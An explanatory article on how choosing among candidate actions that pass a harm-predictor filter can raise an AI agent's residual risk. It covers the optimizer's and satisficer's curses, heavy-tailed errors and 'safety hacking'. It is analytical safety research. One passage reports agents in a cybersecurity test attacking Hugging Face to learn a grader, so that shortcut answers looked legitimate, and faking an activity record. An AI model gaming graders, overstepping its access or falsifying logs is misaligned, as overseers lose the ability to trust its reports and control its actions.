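# The optimizer's curse in AI agents whose candidate actions are filtered by a harm predictor

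## What is the optimizer's curse, and what is a propose-and-filter agent?

A propose-and-filter agent is an AI system that chooses actions using two parts. The *actor* proposes candidate actions that would achieve a task. The *harm predictor*, a separate model, estimates the probability that each candidate causes harm, and the system rejects any candidate whose estimate is too high. Some AI safety researchers favour this design because it separates predicting harm from pursuing the task.

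The optimizer's curse comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate will on average get less than that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. A propose-and-filter agent also chooses using uncertain estimates, so it may tend to pick candidates whose danger the predictor has missed.

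### The parts of the design

For example, a company might ask an agent to close a security hole in a payment service while customers are using it. The actor drafts 50 ways to do so. Some install a vendor's patch, some rewrite the faulty code, some switch off the affected feature, and one restores an old copy of the whole database. The harm predictor estimates the chance that each draft will take the service down, lose data or open a new hole. The system drops every draft with an estimated chance of 1% or more, picks one of the rest and carries it out. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a similar case, in which a predictor estimates whether a software patch will repair a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness. The system then compares those estimates with limits that people set beforehand.

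The number of drafts is the *candidate count*, N, which is 50 here. The 1% limit is the *threshold*, and a draft rated below it is a *passing action*. Since many drafts may pass, the system also needs a *selection rule*. It could choose a passing action at random, the first one to pass, the one with the lowest predicted harm, or the one with the highest *task score*, which is the system's estimate of how well an action serves the task, separate from its predicted harm.

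Now suppose that 10 of the 50 drafts would do harm. The predictor rejects eight of them and passes two. A harmful action that passes is a *false acceptance*. (Some papers call this a false positive of the safety check, others a false negative of the harm check.) The predictor also rejects two of the 40 harmless drafts, so 40 drafts pass in all. The share of passing actions that are harmful is the *contamination*, here two in 40, or 5%. The *residual risk* is the probability that the action the system finally takes is harmful despite the filter. If the system picks a passing draft at random, residual risk equals contamination. Other selection rules can make it higher or lower. Suppose the system instead picks the passing draft with the highest task score, and that draft is harmful in 15% of decisions like this one. The rise from 5% to 15% is *amplification*, which results from how the system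 chooses among passing actions.

Contamination depends on the actor as well as the predictor. If the actor produces a worse set of drafts, in which 30 of the 50 are harmful, the same predictor with the same error rates passes six harmful drafts and 19 harmless ones, and contamination rises from 5% to 24%. Contamination can occur even when the predictor is *calibrated*, meaning that its percentages match frequencies. Among actions to which a calibrated predictor gives a 1% chance of harm, 1% prove harmful.

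Lu and Bengio list several options for when no draft passes: the system can ask the actor for a revised plan, send the decision to a human, or fall back on a safe default. How safe a default is depends on the situation. In the payment example, the security hole stays open for as long as the agent does nothing.

Recent guardrails for agents built on large language models mostly have the agent try again after they reject an action. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, includes a guardrail that takes the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and one candidate action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If the action is unrelated or unsafe, the guardrail returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a different action from the same state. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always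 Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares a binding filter with an advisory predictor. In the advisory set-up, the actor decides whether to consult the predictor and may go ahead whatever the forecast. In the binding set-up, a guard intercepts the candidate action, and the actor may revise a blocked action until a fixed budget runs out, with each revision assessed again.

These systems check one proposal at a time, whereas the agent in the payment example drafts 50 at once. But an agent that keeps trying until a proposal passes is also selecting among candidates. It picks the first one that passes, and its number of candidates is the number of attempts.

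### Why harm prediction gets its own model

The fullest case for separating the system that pursues a goal from the one that judges safety comes from work on *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) start from the worry that nobody knows how to give a capable agent goals that reliably exclude unwanted behaviour. Written instructions leave gaps, much as laws leave loopholes, and a powerful search for ways to reach a goal tends to find them. If one system both pursued the goal and judged the safety of its own plans, that search would also affect the safety judgement.

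Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency needs three ingredients: intelligence, the means to act in the world, and goals. A Scientist AI has intelligence but almost no means to act, since it only outputs probabilities, and its designers train it in a way meant to leave it without goals. It could help scientists directly, but it could also filter the actions of an agent that does have goals. As a filter, it estimates the probability that a proposed action breaks at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The estimate covers several readings because safety rules are vague. For example, a rule against disrupting customers may or may not cover two minutes of downtime at night. The predictor should also assign probability to rival explanations of the evidence, so that if two fit equally well and only one implies harm, its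 estimate reflects both.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later made the rule more exact. Its guardrail withholds an output if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a threshold α. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If the chance of harm is 0.1% when the output is withheld and 1% when it is released, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 blocks the output and a threshold of 3 allows it. Measuring the increase leaves out harm that would have happened anyway. The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and according to the paper, settings where withholding carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

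The predictor is "disinterested" in the sense that training does not reward it for what its predictions bring about in the world, so training gives no direct advantage to a predictor that understates harm in order to steer events. The paper formalises this as a theorem that bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor by the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training, of any group of predictors with about the same loss (their score on the training objective). The second is the factor by which training could enlarge that share. The paper argues that the product is probably small, because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, but it acknowledges that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

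The theorem covers harm from hidden goals in the predictor, but not harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A wholly honest predictor might still give the database restore a 0.5% chance of harm when it would wipe out a week of payments. Such mistakes are scattered, and they might stay rare in practice if the agent took a random action now and then. But an agent that drafts 50 candidates and chooses among them does not sample the mistakes evenly, and its choices could systematically favor actions whose harm the predictor underestimates.

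Separating the two jobs also lets the actor be simple. A *bounded actor* has a short planning horizon, a narrow task or a limited search, and it leaves predicting harm to another component. Bengio and colleagues recommended limits of this kind in 2025. Designers can confine an agent's knowledge to one field, restrict its actions, or let it plan only a short way ahead. A driving system, for instance, only needs to control the car. An actor with such limits has little ability to plan a long scheme to get past the filter. Limiting the actor also makes it easier to meet another requirement from Bengio and colleagues, that the guardrail be at least as capable as the system it guards.

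However, a bounded actor does not foresee the harm in its own proposals, so all the foresight has to come from the predictor. The actor may propose a fix that works today but corrupts the backups next month, because it does not plan that far ahead. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model agents, illustrates what the predictor must then do. It uses the task history and the proposed action to forecast the next state, and gives separate scores for immediate hazard and for risk accumulated over the sequence, since a step that looks harmless may complete a harmful series. A short planning horizon also does not limit the number of candidates, N. A simple actor that uses little compute may well propose more candidates than a sophisticated one, so keeping N small requires a limit on the search itself.

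### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider a decision maker with several options. Each option has a true value, defined as what an analysis with unlimited time and money would find, and an estimate from a more limited analysis. The estimates are unbiased, so the errors for any given option average out to zero. The decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate. The disappointment is that estimate minus the option's true value.

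In their simplest example, there are three options, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the three is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero.

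More options make the gap wider. The paper gives figures for up to ten options, and the same calculation extends them to 50 and 100.

| Number of options, all truly worth 0 | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The expected disappointment is measured in standard deviations of the estimates, so it grows in proportion to their noise. It also grows with the number of options, quickly at first and then slowly. With ten options it is one and a half standard deviations, and doubling from 50 to 100 options adds only about a quarter of one.

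It can seem odd that unbiased estimates do not prevent this. Lack of bias is a property of an option that someone names before seeing the estimates. The decision maker names the option afterwards, because of its estimate. An estimate can be high because the option is good or because the error happened to be favourable, and a search for the highest estimate collects both. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in one line. Let V stand for estimates and μ for true values, let s be the selected option and b the option that is truly best. Then

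V(s) − μ(s) ≥ V(s) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than s. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so the error on the far right averages zero, and the disappointment on the far left averages zero or more.

Unbiased estimates also differ from calibrated ones. Estimates are unbiased if repeated estimates of the same option are right on average, and calibrated if they are right on average across all the options that received the same estimate. A person choosing by the estimates needs something closer to calibration. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation, which in effect turns unbiased estimates into calibrated ones if the prior is sound.

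The size of the optimizer's curse depends on how far apart the options' true values are. It is largest when they are equal, because then the errors alone decide the choice. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a fault in the simulation made some of the figures in their 2006 paper wrong. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right ones. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The average disappointment falls to 0.21 at two standard deviations and 0.07 at three. The curse therefore fades as the options spread out, but more slowly than the original figures suggested. Actions that have passed a harm filter are probably nearer the worst case, because their ratings are all under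 1% and may well differ by less than the predictor's error.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the errors in the estimates are positively correlated. Smith and Winkler take two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the better-looking option is overestimated on average by half the fixed amount. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, and the bias disappears. Fifty ways of repairing one payment service have much in common, including how fragile the service is, so a predictor's errors about them will be partly shared, which reduces the distortion in choosing among them. However, a shared error can let many dangerous drafts through at once.

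The optimizer's curse means that the chosen option will tend to be worse than its estimate, but it can still be better than the alternatives. In the example of three worthless options, choosing the highest estimate makes no difference, because every option is worth zero. When the options differ, choosing the highest estimate will usually still beat choosing at random. A commenter raised this objection to *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, an online essay which argues that most proposals for aligning AI with human values will fail under strong optimization for reasons of this kind. The objection seems right, and it also applies to filters. An agent that takes the passing action with the lowest predicted harm should expect that action to be more dangerous than predicted, though it may still be safer than the average action that passes the filter. This reassurance doesn't extend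 to an agent that takes the passing action with the highest task score, because that agent isn't maximizing safety.

### Auctions and thresholds

Capen, Clapp and Campbell described a related problem, the *winner's curse*, much earlier, in a 1971 paper on competitive bidding for a petroleum engineering journal. Suppose several companies bid for the right to drill the same tract. The oil is worth about the same to each of them, but none knows how much is there, so each makes an estimate. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win, and it tends to be the one that overestimated the most. The optimizer's curse doesn't require rival bidders, because it can affect a single decision maker choosing from a list of options.

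A harm filter accepts every candidate on the right side of a threshold instead of looking for the best one, so neither of these curses quite describes it. A closer match is the *satisficer's curse*, which affects people who satisfice, meaning they accept an option because it looks good enough. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) defines it as the systematic overvaluation that arises whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. He regards it as the most general of the three.

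Suppose a single option is truly worth zero, its estimate is unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the option is accepted only if the estimate is above 1. The estimate is above 1 about 16% of the time, and when it is, it averages 1.53. The average disappointment is therefore almost the same as from picking the best-looking of ten worthless options, even though there is only one option here.

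A harm filter selects for underestimates instead of overestimates, because drafts with low estimates of harm pass and those with high estimates fail. A draft that is certain to cause harm passes only if the predictor underestimates its risk. Harm can also come from risk that the threshold is meant to allow. For example, a draft with a true 0.5% chance of harm and a correct estimate of 0.5% passes a 1% threshold. If that draft causes harm, the estimate was still correct. Both kinds of harm count towards contamination. The selection rule then chooses among the drafts that pass, and amplification can arise at this step.

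### Noise, extremes and gaming

Selection can also make a measure fail in ways that don't involve random error. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the *regressional* kind, which includes the optimizer's curse, the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so selecting on the measure also selects on noise. In the *extremal* kind, strong selection reaches unfamiliar cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal, such as a repair unlike anything in the predictor's training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between these two kinds to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal failures harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.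 The *causal* kind arises when changing the measure doesn't affect the goal. For example, a reassuring comment in the code might lower a patch's predicted harm without making the patch safer. The *adversarial* kind is deliberate gaming. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of optimization against learned scores, set gaming aside because its models were too weak for it, but agents have since become strong enough. Lu and Bengio recount how OpenAI agents in a 2026 cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how an automated grader worked so that answers they had reached by a shortcut would look legitimate. The agents also found ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. Gaming requires an actor with some understanding of the filter, but a bounded actor that drafts actions without knowing about the filter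 can still run into noise and unfamiliar extremes unintentionally.

An actor proposes N candidate actions. The harm predictor gives each candidate i a predicted harm p(i), and the candidate passes if p(i) is below a threshold τ. The selection rule then picks one passing action, s. If no candidate passes, the fallback replaces s. Residual risk, R, is the probability that s causes harm. Contamination, C, is the probability that a passing action picked at random is harmful, and amplification is R minus C. The problem is to determine how R depends on N, the selection rule and the predictor's errors.

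## Does proposing more candidates make the chosen action more dangerous?

The answer depends on how the agent chooses among the actions that pass the filter. If it picks one at random or takes the first to pass, extra candidates don't make the chosen action more dangerous in a given situation, but the agent is more likely to find an action it can take. If it picks the action with the lowest predicted harm, extra candidates usually make the chosen action safer, though less safe than predicted. If the predictor sometimes makes very large errors, extra candidates can stop helping or even make the chosen action more dangerous.

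### What the filter lets through

Three numbers determine contamination. The harmful share, h, is the fraction of the actor's proposals that would do harm. The miss rate, m, is the fraction of harmful proposals that pass the filter. The false-alarm rate, f, is the fraction of harmless proposals that the filter rejects. Out of all proposals, a share hm is harmful and passes, and a share (1 − h)(1 − f) is harmless and passes. Contamination is therefore

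C = hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − f)).

In the payment example, h was 20%, m was 20% and f was 5%, which gives the same 5% as before.

Now take a much better predictor, which misses only 2% of harmful drafts and rejects 10% of harmless ones. If 5% of the drafts are harmful, contamination is 0.12%. If half are harmful, it is 2.2%. If 99% are harmful, it is 69%, so most of what passes would do harm even though the predictor still catches 98% of the harmful drafts. The reason is easier to see in odds:

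C / (1 − C) = h / (1 − h) × m / (1 − f).

This predictor divides the odds of harm by 45, whatever the actor proposes. That is plenty when harmful drafts are rare, but when they outnumber harmless ones by 99 to one, the odds that a draft is harmful are still about 2.2 to one after filtering.

The harmful share of drafts can reach 99% when the danger comes from the situation rather than the details of the plan. If the payment service's backups have silently failed, nearly every draft that touches the database could lose data. A bounded actor wouldn't notice and would keep proposing such drafts. A filter can therefore have very low contamination on ordinary tasks and very high contamination on a few unusual ones, even if its error rates are the same on all of them.

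### Taking a random passing action, or the first

Suppose the actor draws its drafts independently and doesn't learn from rejections. Taking the first draft that passes is then equivalent to picking a passing draft at random, because the drafts arrive in random order. Under either rule, if any draft passes, the action taken is harmful with probability C, whether the actor proposed one draft or 1,000.

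However, N does affect how often something passes. Let q be the chance that a single draft passes, which is hm + (1 − h)(1 − f). If the agent uses a harmless fallback whenever nothing passes, the chance that a decision ends in harm is

C × (1 − (1 − q)^N).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the matching formula for AI systems that generate several answers to a question and submit one that a fallible verifier accepts. (A verifier is any automatic check on an answer, such as a set of software tests or a second language model acting as a judge.) With m at 2% and f at 10%, the formula gives these figures:

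| Harmful share of drafts | Chance that one draft passes | Contamination | Harm per decision, N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 46% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 2.9% | 69% | 2.0% | 17% | 65% |

In the top row, extra candidates hardly matter because the first one usually passes the filter. In the bottom row, the filter blocks a single candidate 97% of the time, and the agent then does nothing. With up to 100 candidates, one passes 95% of the time, and it is usually harmful. The extra candidates increase the danger, even though the predictor is no worse, because the agent rarely falls back on doing nothing.

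Extra candidates also raise the chance of ending up with a harmless action, from 0.9% to 30% in the same bottom row. A larger N also makes a stricter threshold practical. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the miss rate to 0.2% but rejects half of all harmless drafts. With 100 drafts, of which 99% are harmful on average, the chance of harm falls from 65% to 14%, and the chance of a harmless action rises to 36%, because a harmful draft is less likely to pass the filter before a harmless one does. Iyengar found a similar pattern in data from a software agent whose patches a language model checked. With one attempt per problem, a threshold of 0.5 on the checker's score reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt when the checker rejected a good patch. The best plan used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for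 four or more. That plan maximised problems solved, with no extra penalty for bad patches, so a safety filter should be stricter at every N, but it should probably also get stricter as N grows.

### Why later attempts are riskier

The formula treats h as fixed, but h varies across situations, and an agent usually doesn't know which kind of situation it is in. This changes the result for an agent that keeps proposing candidates until one passes the filter.

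Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with programming problems. They had language models write at least 200 programs for each problem in the HumanEval benchmark, and used the benchmark's short tests as the verifier. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which of the accepted programs were correct. They gave one point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for an incorrect one that passed the short tests, and gave zero points if no program passed. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the scoring did not penalize the attempts themselves. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

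The number of attempts worth making is limited because problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems get an accepted program at once, so those still unsolved after several rejections are mostly hard, and accepted programs for hard problems are more often wrong. Each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, so in a single known situation every accepted program would have the same chance of being wrong, and it would be best either to keep trying indefinitely or never to start.

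Stroebl and colleagues also give a simple model of this, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They treat 58% of problems as easy and the rest as hard. An attempt is correct 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. With these values, a program accepted on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time, compared with 42% for one accepted on the second attempt and 58% for one accepted on the third.

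The same thing should happen with a harm filter. Suppose that 99% of drafts are harmful in one decision out of 100, and 5% are harmful in the other 99. With the predictor above, a draft that passes on the first attempt is harmful 0.14% of the time. After three rejections, there is a 76% chance that the agent is facing a decision where 99% of drafts are harmful, and a draft that passes on the fourth attempt is harmful 6.6% of the time. Over all decisions, allowing up to 100 attempts instead of one raises the share of taken actions that are harmful from 0.14% to 0.77%. A run of rejections is therefore evidence that the situation is dangerous, and an agent that responds only by trying again ignores that evidence.

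The programming experiments are about incorrect code, not harmful actions. The share of false acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and slowly for others, such as the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference. But the mechanism requires only that situations vary in difficulty and that the filter sometimes errs, and both are true of harm filters.

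### Weak actors and strong actors

The miss rate also depends on the actor. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often than stronger models'. In many cases, a weaker model's accepted programs were less reliable than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, so no number of retries would make the weaker model as reliable as that single attempt.

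The tests were better at catching a weak model's mistakes than a strong model's. Iyengar calculated the miss rate, the share of incorrect programs that passed the original tests, for 17 models on the same benchmark. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Vicuna-7B still has higher contamination because so many more of its programs are wrong.

If this holds for harm, the filter may recognise a bounded actor's harmful drafts more easily, but the actor may also produce more of them. Developers can't measure m with one actor and assume it holds for another. If the predictor gives a score, they can at least reset the threshold for each actor. Iyengar compared a larger and a smaller Llama model using 19 learned scorers. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's for 16 of the 19 scorers. When Iyengar reset the threshold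 for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared.

### Taking the lowest predicted harm

An agent could instead take the draft that the predictor rates as safest. That choice is subject to the optimizer's curse in its original form, with harm in place of value.

Suppose each draft has a true harm level, such as its log-odds of harm, where lower is safer. True levels follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the predictor's rating is the true level plus an independent normal error with the same mean and standard deviation. Because the true level and the error vary equally, on average half of any unusually low rating comes from the draft's true level and the other half is error.

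| Drafts (N) | Average rating of the lowest-rated draft | Its average true level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −2.18 | −1.09 |
| 100 | −3.55 | −1.77 |
| 1,000 | −4.58 | −2.29 |

With 100 drafts, the chosen one has a rating 3.55 below the mean but a true level only 1.77 below it. If a typical draft has a 1% chance of harm, the chosen draft would have a rating of about 0.03% and a true chance of about 0.17%. The rating understates the danger nearly sixfold, but the chosen action is still about six times safer than a typical one. In this model, each extra candidate makes the chosen action a little safer on average but also makes its rating more misleading.

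The misleading rating matters when the agent compares it with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is −3. A single draft is rated below it 1.7% of the time, but if the agent writes 100 drafts, at least one is rated below it 82% of the time. The drafts that pass have an average true level of −1.75, well above the threshold. So although the lowest-rated draft is a better choice than a random one, the agent may still be wrong to act at all.

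### When a better rating stops meaning a safer action

The steady improvement in that table depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show how the result depends on the error distribution. They study the learned reward scores that developers use to train language models, but the mathematics is general. They treat a score as the sum of a true value and an independent error, and calculate the average true value of options scoring above a cut-off. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare faster than exponentially, this average grows without limit as the cut-off rises, provided that true values have no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average eventually falls back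 to that of an option picked at random, which is the "catastrophic Goodhart" of the title.

The difference comes from how very low harm ratings usually arise. With normally distributed errors, a very low rating usually takes both a fairly safe draft and a fairly large underestimate of its harm, because either one alone would have to be so extreme that it is very unlikely. With heavy-tailed errors, the most likely cause is a single huge underestimate, which can happen to a dangerous draft almost as easily as to a safe one.

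*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) reports a similar result for competition between firms. In its model, half the firms start with high skill, each firm's performance is its skill plus a fixed amount of luck, and the worst performers go out of business in each period. If luck follows a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms among the survivors keeps rising. If luck follows a long-tailed distribution, the share rises at first and then falls back towards one half. The paper proves that this return to the starting share happens exactly when the distribution of luck is long-tailed, meaning that a value above some very high level is almost sure to be above a slightly higher level too. In the borderline case of exponential tails, harder selection eventually makes no difference to the share.

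Their model applies directly to a harm filter. Suppose half the drafts are harmful, and safe drafts get ratings one unit lower than harmful ones on average. The table shows contamination as the threshold becomes stricter, for normal errors and for errors from the Cauchy distribution, a standard example with a very long tail.

| Threshold, in units below the middle rating of harmful drafts | Contamination, normal errors | Contamination, Cauchy errors |
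|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 33% |
| 2 | 13% | 37% |
| 3 | 6% | 41% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 47% |

With Cauchy errors, tightening the threshold beyond one unit lets fewer drafts through but makes those that pass more dangerous. Choosing the draft with the lowest of N harm ratings has much the same effect, since a larger N pushes the chosen rating further into the tail.

To see which kind of error learned scorers make, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two reward models. They also scored 16,000 language model outputs with the larger one. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A normal distribution has light tails, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so this is mildly reassuring. But neither model was a harm predictor, and the theorem that guarantees steady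 improvement requires errors to be independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

### Drafts that are harder to judge

Proposing more drafts can lead to a more dangerous choice even when the predictor's errors aren't heavy-tailed. It is enough for some drafts to be harder to judge than others. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu made this point about success in a 2012 model, which *A normative theory of luck* reviews. In some settings, early luck compounds and outweighs merit. The most extreme successes tend to come from those settings, so the most successful people may have less merit on average than those who did moderately well.

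The harm version keeps the normal model, but one draft in ten is of an unfamiliar kind, for which the standard deviation of the predictor's error is 3 instead of 1. True levels are distributed as before for both kinds. When a familiar draft gets a low rating, its true level is on average half as far below the mean as the rating is, compared with only a tenth as far for an unfamiliar draft.

| Rating | Share of drafts with this rating that are unfamiliar | Average true level |
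|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10% | −0.92 |
| −3 | 23% | −1.22 |
| −4 | 55% | −1.12 |
| −5 | 88% | −0.74 |
| −6 | 99% | −0.64 |

A draft rated −6 is more dangerous on average than one rated −2. The unfamiliar drafts are no more dangerous than the others, but they receive almost all of the extreme ratings, and their ratings carry little information. If an agent picks the lowest-rated draft, the chosen action has a true harm level of about −0.9 whether the agent drafts ten actions or 100, and about −0.8 with 1,000, so extra drafts don't help at first and then make the choice slightly more dangerous. Each kind of error is normally distributed, so a test for heavy tails might well not detect a problem. Unreliable ratings of unfamiliar actions seem a more realistic worry for harm predictors than truly heavy-tailed errors, because agents propose unusual actions now and then, and a predictor's training data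 includes few examples of them.

Iyengar proves a more general result that doesn't depend on the shape of the errors. As N grows, the accuracy of the top-scoring answer approaches the accuracy of answers at the very top of the score range. For a harm filter, this means that residual risk approaches the harmful share among drafts with the lowest harm ratings. That share could be much lower or much higher than contamination, and finding out which requires labelled examples from that end of the range.

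Results in the same paper are mixed. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing an answer that language-model judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when using a single judge's verdict. For the software patches, choosing the highest-scoring patch beat every fixed threshold whenever there were two or more attempts. So choosing the highest-scoring candidate often works, but it failed on GPQA, where the verifiers probably had the most trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

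Checking each draft again would help if the predictor made a fresh error each time. Denrell and colleagues prove that when luck changes from one period to the next, selection keeps raising the share of skilled firms, however long the tail of the luck distribution. The early rounds, where the bar is moderate, remain informative. But repeated checks remove only the error that varies between checks, and a predictor that misjudges a draft once may well misjudge it again. Among about 11,000 wrong answers to the MATH-500 problems, Iyengar found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, drawn at random from the eight judges, raised the share of wrong answers accepted on MATH-500 from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

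### Taking the most useful action

Both the random choice and the lowest-harm choice ignore how well an action does the task. Developers will often want the agent to take the action with the highest task score among those that pass the filter. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this rule and shows that the outcome depends on how the scores of harmful candidates that pass the filter compare with those of harmless ones.

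### When the candidates resemble each other

These calculations all treat the drafts as independent, but drafts for the same task are similar, so their ratings tend to be correlated. If the ratings were independent, the lowest of 100 would be on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8, it is only 1.12 below, which is slightly less extreme than the lowest of five independent ratings.

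In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helps only to a limited extent, since models tend to fail on the same problems. For one pair of models, the success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80.

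Similarity between drafts mainly affects whether the harm predictor's misses occur together, rather than how often it misses a given draft. Suppose that all 100 drafts for a task are harmful and the predictor misses 2% of harmful drafts. If the misses are independent, at least one draft passes 87% of the time. If the drafts are so alike that the predictor misses either all of them or none, something passes only 2% of the time. Proposing many drafts is much less dangerous in that case, because the later drafts don't give the predictor new chances to fail. But when it does fail, all 100 drafts pass, and no selection rule can find a safe one. An operator who saw 100 approved plans might also wrongly treat the approvals as 100 separate pieces of evidence that the action was safe.

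## What happens when the agent takes the most useful action that passes?

Taking the passing action with the highest task score can be safer or more dangerous than picking a passing action at random, depending on whether harmful or harmless passing actions more often reach the very highest scores. If harmful ones do, the risk eventually rises with the number of candidates, and with enough candidates the agent will almost certainly choose a harmful action, even if the filter hardly ever passes one. If harmless ones do, taking the top-scoring action is safer than picking at random.

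### Safety hacking

Wachi and colleagues analyse a procedure they call constrained best-of-N, which applies the propose-and-filter design to text. A language model writes N outputs independently, and a safety model serves as the harm predictor, passing each output whose safety rating reaches a threshold. The system returns the passing output with the highest *learned reward*, which is a reward model's prediction of how good people would find the output. The learned reward corresponds to the task score. If nothing passes, the system abstains.

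They define *safety hacking* as returning an output that passes the safety model but violates the true safety standard. The definition doesn't require intent. The language model generates its outputs without any information about the filter, and the last step only selects the passing output with the highest usefulness score.

According to the paper, harmful outputs contaminate the set that passes when the safety model misses them, and the reward model's ranking amplifies the problem. If the reward model ranks harmful outputs highly, the agent can have a large chance of choosing one even when they make up a small share of the outputs that pass.

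In the payment example, 40 drafts pass and two of them are harmful. Suppose one of the two closes the security hole by switching off the service's fraud checks, which use the same faulty code. The task score measures how fully and quickly a draft closes the hole and how little downtime it causes, and this draft does best on all of these. An agent that chose at random among the 40 would pick it 2.5% of the time, but an agent that takes the highest task score picks it every time. A more accurate filter would let fewer such drafts through, but it wouldn't change the scores of those that still pass.

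### Why the highest scores decide the outcome

Choose any task score t. Let a be the probability that a single draft is harmless, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b be the same probability for a harmful draft. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful choice is at least

(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N.

This is the probability that no harmless passing draft scores above t while at least one harmful passing draft does. Whenever that happens, the top-scoring draft must be harmful. The chance of a harmful choice is also at most

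1 − (1 − b)^N + (1 − a − b)^N.

The second bound comes from the opposite event, in which at least one harmless passing draft scores above t and no harmful one does. The agent is then certain to choose a harmless draft, so the risk is at most the probability that this event doesn't occur. Both bounds hold for every t, and they are usually tightest when t is high.

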